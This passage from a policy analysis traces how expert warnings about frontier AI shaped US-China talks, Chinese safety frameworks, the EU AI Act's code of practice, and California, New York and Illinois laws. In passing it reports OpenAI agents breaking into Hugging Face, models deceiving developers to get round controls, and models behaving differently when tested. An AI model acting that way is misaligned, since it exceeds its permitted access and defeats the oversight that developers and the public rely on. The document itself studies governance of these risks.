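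The government avoided choosing between them. In February 2025, alongside the Paris summit, a group of universities, research centres and ministry think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes, but its main job was to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues found no sign of separate staff or a budget in mid-2025, and its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one.

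The association's launch document repeats ideas from the dialogues. It calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that might threaten humanity, an idea from the Venice statement. It also says the international community should be able to curb the "operation of dangerous models", a phrase that the IDAIS signatories had used in Beijing eleven months earlier. But several of the people behind the association had signed those statements, so the similarity shows that they took their ideas into a new organisation, not that any ministry accepted them.

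Official support became clearer that July. Huo Fupeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said publicly that the institutions had set up the association with government support, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. Singer and colleagues think that the government mainly wanted a place in international discussions, but that the experts were sincerely worried.

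The association also gave the experts a way to influence companies. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. At the association's session in Shanghai in July 2025, organisers released a new version with five more signatories. Two employees of the state academy that runs the scheme had signed the IDAIS statement that same week. Despite this close link, the new text refers to risks "in frontier fields" without defining them, and no longer mentions AI agents.

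### China's safety framework and Xi's warning

The government's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to the scientists' explanation of the danger. A national standards committee published it in September 2024, six months after the Beijing dialogue. It covers the risk that AI could copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to take control from people, which is close to two of the Beijing red lines. The September 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles and gave more attention to weapons misuse. The framework is non-binding guidance. The committee could also have found these ideas in the wider research literature, so only drafts or minutes could show whether it used the IDAIS text.

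The known route of expert influence on the party's top leaders ran outside IDAIS. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's two dozen most senior officials, held a study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who is not on the published lists of IDAIS signatories, gave the briefing. The official summary refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and to plans for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Three months later, Zheng warned in a speech that AI in charge of its own training might develop beyond human control.

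Hinton met a Politburo member, the Shanghai party secretary Chen Jining, in July 2025, and later met a vice minister of science. The official summaries mention safety but don't show whether anyone discussed loss of control.

On 17 July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference that governments must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that this is his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. She doubts that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the phrase. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

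In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, offers another explanation, which is that Chinese officials saw the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while their own models lagged behind, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. If Lu is right, China's technical progress gave its leaders a reason to listen to advice they had been hearing for years. This fits Haas's theory fairly well, since he does not expect governments to act on expert knowledge before they feel they need it.

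### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. The dispute over restrictions probably did much to stall the talks, and the American election that autumn left little time to revive them.

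In Peru on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi did reach one understanding, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, so it is unusually well documented, but it was not a treaty and had no means of verification. It also required little of Washington, which had already adopted the same policy for its own weapons. The scientists' red lines, by contrast, concerned what AI systems themselves might do.

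Official contact on AI resumed under Donald Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. Commentators at Fudan University thought the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two countries. Junmin Wang, a sociologist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* on the summit, saw no major breakthrough in science and technology. The Trump administration was much less interested in wider talks. Tanner and colleagues report that the senior White House adviser it sent to July's Global Dialogue in Geneva emphasised adoption and economic growth.

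On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That kept the negotiators away from the kind of dispute that had damaged the Geneva meeting.

Trump hosted Xi in Washington a few days later, and both governments then confirmed in writing that they would hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the White House fact sheet left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and reported that both sides had accepted Trump's preferred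 term, but the Chinese foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, around the time of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said in a speech beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would be useful, but it falls well short of the verification the scientists had asked for, which would let one country check another's claims.

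The most striking result of the Shenzhen talks rests on Bessent's account. After returning home, he told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) words the rule as covering "any military decisions", which is far broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements.

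But the understanding on military AI is also much less certain. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account of the meeting contained only the familiar formula about keeping AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Those details matter a great deal, because an officer who approves a long list of targets without reading it is still "involved" in the decision.

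### Experts, trade or fear

The table matches the scientists' main requests with what the two governments did.

| Request, with the date of the statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and independent audits (October 2023, March 2024) | Safety checks from 2023, mainly for political content; voluntary company commitments in December 2024 and July 2025 | Reporting of safety tests from October 2023, revoked in January 2025; voluntary early access for security agencies from June 2026 |
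| Red lines for AI systems (March 2024) | Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024; revised safety framework, September 2025 | Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 |
| International verification (September 2024) | Proposal for mutually recognised safety testing, July 2025 | Plan to exchange testing methods with China, November 2026 |
| Incident reporting (October 2023, September 2024) | Channel with the United States, September 2026 | Channel with China, September 2026 |
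| Protection against AI-enabled attacks (April 2026) | Xi's call for joint efforts against misuse, September 2026 | Order on cyber defence and classified testing, June 2026 |

The incident channel is the best match, and it reaches the fourth rung of the ladder of influence, voluntary commitments. It is also one of the easiest requests to grant, because neither government has to restrain its companies.

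Trade bargaining partly explains when the channel appeared. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) describes how Bessent handled AI and trade in the same talks before the September summit. The year's summits also produced a new board to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese promises to buy American farm products. Both leaders benefited from having something to announce on AI. But trade does not explain why they chose an incident channel, and there is no evidence that either side made a tariff concession to get it.

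Fear of incidents explains the choice better. Bessent summoned the heads of American banks in April over Mythos, and five months later he proposed that the two governments warn each other. July's break-in at Hugging Face gave him another reason, although it probably did not start the talks. Asia Times (2026) notes that Reuters reported the planned dialogue on 21 July, a day after OpenAI connected its own models to the break-in. Officials had almost certainly begun planning before then.

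There is also a case for crediting the scientists, who had proposed incident reporting in Venice two years earlier. In July 2025 Concordia AI also helped to run a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Its co-hosts included the Carnegie Endowment and the Tsinghua institutes that Xue and Fu lead. The workshop's subject was so close to that of the later agreement that it is the first place to look for a link. But its rules forbade participants to reveal who said what, and no public evidence connects it to Bessent's staff or their Chinese counterparts. Officials could also have thought of a hotline without the scientists, since the United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963.

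The speeches by Bengio and the company heads at the Security Council on 23 September can't have prompted the American proposal, because Bessent had made it three days earlier. On the available evidence, fear of incidents best explains what the United States wanted, and trade diplomacy gave it the opportunity to make the proposal. Expert influence is easier to see in China's official language, and much of that influence came through domestic advisers who were active before IDAIS existed.

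### Whether informal talks are worth having

Singer and colleagues argue that ideas about safety can spread between rival countries without a treaty if each government finds its own reasons to adopt them. Such ideas may also outlast a formal agreement that one side resents. Zhipu, for example, was the only Chinese company to sign the international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. He may have signed both because he already cared about safety, but the dialogue at least gave him foreign colleagues working on the same problem.

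Scientists also kept meeting, in Venice and Shanghai, during the long gap in official talks after Geneva, so the governments did not have to start from nothing in 2026. At an October discussion reported by China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named two technical problems the countries could work on without binding promises: how to build test environments that really contain a model, and how to evaluate a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed starting with limited exchanges about incidents that are already public. Both had modest aims, and Sheehan hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

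James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, was more sceptical. Asked whether arms control was a suitable model for AI at this stage, he replied, "The short answer is no." He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. His objection damages the hopes behind IDAIS, because the scientists' main proposals depend on common thresholds and trustworthy checks. They had recognised this problem in Venice, when they asked for money to study verification.

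Sceptics can also question whether Chinese experts are independent enough to change government policy. The heads of Chinese universities are usually party officials, and research priorities follow national goals. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by Dong from Fu Ying's centre, uses Xi's message about safety and prosperity to present China's approach as a distinctive contribution to the world, so an adviser's institute was helping to spread the government's message. The experts may still be sincere, and Yao's warnings go well beyond anything Chinese leaders have said in public. But a Western scientist may find it hard to tell whether a Chinese colleague is advising Beijing or passing on its position.

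Open models are a good test of whether the advice can overcome China's interests. In London the scientists argued that delaying the release of dangerous models is especially important when the weights will be public, because nobody can recall them. But China's developers gain users and influence abroad by giving their models away. Fu Ying had publicly disagreed with Bengio on this in 2025, arguing that open models make problems easier to find. Three months after the London meeting, Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in the same speech in which he warned about loss of control. That July, press reports suggested China might restrict foreign access to some of its open models. Arcesati thought it unclear whether officials were worried about safety or about losing valuable technology to foreigners.

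## Which rules became binding, and how much the experts had to do with them

By December 2026, developers had legal duties concerning the severe risks of frontier AI in the European Union and California, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require companies to assess dangers, publish their safety plans and report accidents. None limits how capable a model may be, and no treaty in force restricts frontier AI on grounds of extreme risk. Experts had a large part in designing the European and Californian rules, though California's legislators removed several of the demands that companies disliked most.

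### Five rules about severe risk

The rules identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The American state laws also exempt smaller companies from the main duties.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (United States, October 2023) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report training, security measures and safety tests to the federal government | None set in the order | Revoked in January 2025 |
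| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, plus others the Commission designates | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California, September 2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
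| RAISE Act (New York, December 2025) | Much as in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, July 2026) | Much as in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |

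The European penalties are much heavier than California's. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to California's main duties. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also sets safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its fines are very small.

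### Biden's order and the number it left behind

Joe Biden's order of October 2023 was the first binding American rule on frontier AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regular schedule for the reports that the order required from AI companies, but Donald Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule.

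In July 2023, while officials were preparing the order, the experts Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic. But that same month, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks, so the order partly made an existing promise compulsory. National security officials also had their own reasons to want the information.

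The order's threshold remained in use after the order ended. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, notes that Wiener used the same figure. He explained that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, and that the largest models so far had probably used about 10²⁵ operations. Tests suggested that those models were not yet dangerous but showed warning signs, so he thought it prudent to check any model trained with ten times as much computing. California, New York and Illinois wrote this reasoning into law long after the federal government abandoned it.

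### How California got from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 is probably the proposed law most directly linked to the warnings of 2023. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation that had published the extinction-risk statement, co-sponsored the bill. The committee's staff quoted both that statement and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter as reasons for concern.

The April 2024 version was demanding. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". This included the ability to help someone make a mass-casualty weapon or cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included the ability to cause that much damage autonomously through acts that would be crimes if a person committed them. A developer that could not rule these out needed a way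 to shut the model down completely, and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations. Legislators later restricted the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Prominent experts then took opposite sides. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it required no licence and relied on companies' own assessments. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought it would do real damage. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, publicised her argument that a compulsory "kill switch" would leave universities without the open models they need for teaching and research. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, sided with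 Li (Fortune, 2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, ignored how people used them, and lacked a basis in evidence. Many technology companies had spent the past year lobbying against AI regulation, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. It is unclear from the veto message how much this lobbying influenced his decision.

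Newsom asked Li to work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, on a report about what the state should do instead. The group consulted widely, although Newsom's choice of Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, looks as if he was picking the advice he wanted. Bengio reviewed the group's draft, as did Arvind Narayanan, who distrusts forecasts of extinction.

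*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any bill. It based its account of the risks on the first full International AI Safety Report, including that report's "evidence dilemma". It concluded that if nobody knows how large the risks are, the law should make companies produce evidence, a practical conclusion that the international writers had not been free to draw. It therefore recommended that companies publish safety information and that states encourage outside evaluation, protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. Experts who disagree about whether AI could escape control can all support these measures, because the case for them does not depend on who is right.

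They also rejected the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing centre. In July he rewrote it around the group's recommendations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the experts may have given him approval to proceed.

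The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) credit the group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. They also name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as possible catastrophic risks. Bommasani and colleagues had given nearly the same list when summarising the risks for which the International AI Safety Report found growing but inconclusive evidence. The list passed from an international assessment to a governor's advisers and into law in about eight months. This is the best documentary trace of that assessment in a binding rule, although the assessment may have justified the provision on loss of control more than inspired it, because SB 1047 had already covered models that commit crimes on their own.

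Legislators then weakened the bill. In July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee planned to add yearly independent audits from 2030, which would carry out one of the experts' recommendations. The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes that followed "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, legislators:

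- dropped the audits;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- narrowed some of the incidents that companies must report to those that cause actual harm;
- let companies keep their risk assessments of models in internal use out of public view, as long as they send summaries to the state.

The narrower definition of an incident has looked worse since July 2026. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it and applies only where the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore argue that California law did not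 require it to report the clearest case so far of what the experts had warned about. The July 2025 draft of the bill also covered loss of control that caused financial damage, which would have made that argument harder.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for large companies. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, as industry groups reminded the committee. The bill's scope therefore can't have changed Newsom's mind. By then he had the expert analysis he had asked for, and the bill had become far easier for companies to accept. It does not require a company to be able to shut a model down or forbid the release of a dangerous one.

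Anthropic told the committee that the law would formalise what it and other leading companies already did and stop competitors from cutting back on safety to get ahead. DuPont had a similar interest in rules that bound its rivals. Because Anthropic had this motive, its support is weak evidence that experts had persuaded the industry to accept a sacrifice, though the motive does not make the law a bad one.

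Experts deserve much of the credit for the kind of law California passed. They turned an argument about how dangerous AI is into disclosure rules that the governor, who had vetoed the first bill, could sign. Industry opposition better explains why those rules require so little.

### New York, Illinois and the return of the audit

New York's RAISE Act started out tougher than SB 53. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025, with public support from Bengio and Hinton, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after its sponsors agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the fines and brought the text close to SB 53. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Paypers, a trade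 publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers.

Illinois copied the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describe Illinois as the first state to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The experts behind the pause letter and the scientists at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety had both asked for independent audits in 2023. But the Illinois auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, so a company could pass by following an unambitious safety plan.

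The idea of yearly audits predates the shocks of 2026. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that Illinois legislators were already considering them. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, though the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model that April may have helped the bill pass. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Mary Edly-Allen, the state senator who sponsored the bill, spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

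OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News, while trade groups objected to its liability rules and its effects on open-source work. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Its leaders may have become more worried, or they may have seen that matching state laws cost less to follow than conflicting ones. Legislators estimated that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a company can hardly avoid their rules by leaving one of them.

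Experts influenced the New York and Illinois laws partly through California's law. Once that law had passed, other legislators could adopt a tested text without debating again whether AI threatens humanity.

### The scientists who wrote Europe's code

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the extinction-risk statement. Its draft regulated AI according to how people used it, so a system for screening job applicants faced stricter rules than a spam filter. This left no obvious place for a model with many possible uses. The Future of Life Institute lobbied from 2021 to bring such models under the law, but ChatGPT's success made the gap hard to ignore. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for them.

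France, Germany and Italy resisted that November. They wanted companies to regulate themselves, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December, and the Act became law in 2024.

One phrase in the EU's AI Act shows the influence of AI safety researchers. The preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks, which is the exact wording of the earlier Bletchley summit declaration. It also adds the risk of models copying themselves, which the declaration had left out.

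The duties take up only a few lines. Developers must test their most capable models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks. The Act leaves it to a code of practice to specify which tests they should run and how much risk is too much.

In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and one of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had worked on frontier AI for the British government. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, and Anka Reuel of the group on companies' internal governance. Both were also working on California's report at the time. Haas tells researchers to look for names that recur on such lists, and here the same few people influenced rules on two continents.

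Nearly a thousand participants could comment on the drafts, and the developers had workshops of their own with the chairs. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company that signs agrees to take these steps:

1. It writes a framework that defines levels of risk and what the company will do at each one.
2. It assesses each covered model for at least four dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
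3. It brings in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.
4. It releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report explaining why.
5. It reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

California makes a company explain how it decides whether to release a model. The European Code goes further by committing the company to hold back a model if the company finds its risks unacceptable. The company still sets its own standard of acceptable risk, though the AI Office can challenge that standard.

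The drafting also reopened the old dispute about which harms should take priority. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks companies had to assess. The third draft made assessing it optional, despite protests from civil society groups. The remaining compulsory list was much closer to the priorities of AI safety researchers than to those of Timnit Gebru or Emily Bender.

Signing the Code is voluntary, because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

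No other experts in this history wrote as much of the text that officials use to judge companies. But the Commission appointed them after the EU had decided to bind developers. That decision owes more to ChatGPT, the EU's long habit of regulating its single market, and perhaps the fact that most of the affected companies are American. The experts' influence is easier to see in the details, such as the inclusion of loss of control. France, Germany and Italy had wanted something closer to a code that companies wrote for themselves, which might well have left it out.

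The Act also gives scientists a permanent role through a scientific panel, whose members can alert the Commission to a dangerous model even if it falls below the computing threshold. So far these arrangements have remained in place despite pressure to loosen the law. In 2026 the EU deferred the Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues report, but those rules are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

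### Binding rules with other aims

China regulated generative AI before Europe or the United States did. Since August 2023, companies that offer such services to the public have had to follow binding rules on training data and content, and to pass a security assessment if their service could influence public opinion. A rule in force since September 2025 requires labels on AI-generated material. The government can stop a service from launching, a stronger power than any American state has. But officials use it mainly to control political content and protect social stability, and the rules extended earlier ones on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 is closer to the scientists' concerns because it calls for better monitoring of AI risks, but it sets no threshold or test for frontier models.

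The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that join agree to assess the risks of AI systems and consider banning some uses. But the treaty exempts national security and sets no limits for frontier models, so even if ratified it would not be a treaty on extreme risk. Its drafters began work before the extinction-risk statement appeared.

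Other international agreements come no closer. In Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials describe as a way for countries to innovate together. The American-led Pax Silica declaration concerns supply chains for computer chips and is not binding. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum whose mandate covers only one more meeting. The understandings between the United States and China are not treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing biological weapons, including with the help of AI, but it does not regulate AI models.

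### What each rule owes to the experts

The table sets each binding rule beside what experts had asked for and the explanation that competes most strongly with their influence.

| Rule | Experts' request that it meets | What experts did | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Government oversight of large training runs | Testified to the Senate | Companies' earlier promises; national security |
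| EU AI Act duties | Compulsory testing and risk reduction | Lobbied from 2021; supplied language on control | ChatGPT; the EU's habit of regulating its market |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation; release only at acceptable risk | Chaired the drafting | The Act already required a code |
| SB 53 | Published safety plans; incident reports; whistleblower protection | Wrote the report on which legislators drew | Large companies already did much of it |
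| RAISE Act | Much as SB 53, with faster incident reports | Backed the stronger original bill | California's example |
| SB 315 | Independent audits | Had called for audits since 2023 | California's and New York's example; company support |
| Chinese rules | Assessment before release, in form only | No clear role in these rules | Control of political content |
| Council of Europe convention | Risk assessment in general terms | No clear role for those who warned of extinction | Human rights policy |

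The experts' contribution is clearest for SB 53 and the European Code, because drafts, named authors and repeated wording link the experts to the text. In both cases, they became involved after politicians had decided that some rule was needed. Legislators were more willing to adopt the experts' methods for learning about a danger than their proposals for limiting it. No law in the table imposes a pause in training or the red lines that scientists at the international dialogues wanted.

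California is still better evidence for epistemic community theory than the EU. The EU imposed most of the costs of its rules on foreign companies, while California regulated an industry that it hosts and depends on. If its legislators had kept the audits and the larger fines, California would be a case of experts persuading a government to accept a serious cost.

### What Congress could change

The warnings produced little binding action internationally, where governments have agreed only to talk, share information and report incidents. There are more binding rules at the domestic level, and most leading Western developers now have legal duties concerning catastrophic risk. These laws regulate what companies must assess and disclose far more than what they may build. The American federal government still has no such law, and Trump's order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation from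 companies.

That gap leaves the state laws vulnerable. Congress could replace all three with a weaker national standard, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject one attempt to block state AI laws, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Subpoenas alone could change a good deal, since Congress could only ask Sam Altman for a briefing on the Hugging Face incident. Legislators could also turn the state rules into federal law, widen the definition of an incident, or revive the AI Kill Switch Act. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged strong legislation much more likely after the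 election (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026), but any bill would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. A treaty would be harder to achieve, because only the president can negotiate one and two-thirds of the Senate would then have to approve it.

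## Why the AI warnings have not worked as the ozone warnings did

Four years after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs, the United States banned most aerosols containing them, and nine years after that governments agreed on a treaty. The AI warnings of 2023 have so far led to laws that mostly require disclosure, and to a channel for the United States and China to report incidents. Much of this difference comes from the problems themselves. Restraint in AI would cost more than giving up CFCs, a country acting alone might gain less from it, and nobody can yet supply a safe substitute. But those features have changed little since 2023, while the American government has changed its policy twice. Domestic politics, company influence and the shocks of 2026 explain those policy changes better.

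### Evidence of harm

Ozone negotiators could point to measured damage, whereas the most serious AI warnings are forecasts. The case for the 1987 treaty also rested largely on computer models, which narrows the difference, but other scientists could repeat the measurement of ozone thinning over Antarctica every spring. The International AI Safety Report separates AI risks that have already caused documented harm, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent, from more uncertain ones that could be severe. Loss of control belonged firmly to the uncertain group until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Researchers still have very few real cases to study.

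Surprise may matter too. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that the ozone hole focused politicians' attention partly because nobody had expected it. Floods and melting ice have less effect because people have heard predictions of them for decades. AI safety researchers had been predicting for years that systems would escape human control, so the July break-in may have had less effect for the same reason.

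Governments could also use chlorine chemistry to define success as returning the chlorine in the atmosphere to its earlier level. AI experts can't offer a comparable target because they still dispute how a loss of control would come about. Lawmakers have mostly used the number of operations in a training run, which measures the size of the effort but is only a loose measure of the danger.

### Substitutes and costs

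Chemists could make refrigerants that worked without chlorine. AI's ability to plan and act without supervision worries experts, but it is also what customers pay for. Some dangers are easier to separate from the product. For example, the International AI Safety Report cites research in which filtering the training data kept models from learning about biological threats. No such remedy exists yet for loss of control, and developers cannot give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

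AI companies also have far more to lose than CFC producers did. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides frontier AI. Developers have announced plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, and the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

American officials found that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer were so much larger than the costs that big errors in either estimate would hardly have mattered. A similar calculation for AI would depend mainly on a disputed probability. If officials used the AI specialists' estimate of extinction risk from the 2022 forecasting tournament instead of the superforecasters', the calculated benefit of preventing extinction would be about eight times as large.

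### Who knows what

Most ozone research was public, but AI developers disclose little about what data they used, what went wrong during development or how their models performed in internal tests. They sometimes have good reasons for this, such as security. The International AI Safety Report adds that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. Training a comparable model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers can't simply repeat the work.

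### Shared harm or an advantage over rivals

Ozone loss threatened every country, though unevenly. Sunstein points out that skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so some developing countries had less to gain from the treaty. A fund that started with $400 million helped bring poorer countries into the treaty.

Sunstein also explains that the United States was so willing to act on ozone because it would have gained even by acting alone. It therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by breaking the rules whatever the others do, although all would gain if everyone kept them.

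For AI, a government's incentives depend on what it believes about the technology's dangers. If it thinks its own companies' systems might escape control, slowing them down protects its citizens even if rivals carry on. If it thinks any country's AI could cause a global catastrophe, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that acting alone may give up an advantage while doing little to reduce the danger. A treaty could solve that problem, but a government that expects the winner of the race to dominate everyone else may not want mutual restraint at all. The scientific dispute therefore contributes to the political one, because experts who agreed on the cause of the danger would also be telling governments whether restraint was worthwhile.

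### Checking compliance

Grundmann notes that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, so governments knew where to look. Frontier AI also comes from a small number of companies, but checking what they do is harder. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to confirm both that the models, data and code a country declares comply with the rules and that the country has no hidden data centres and no undeclared work in the known ones.

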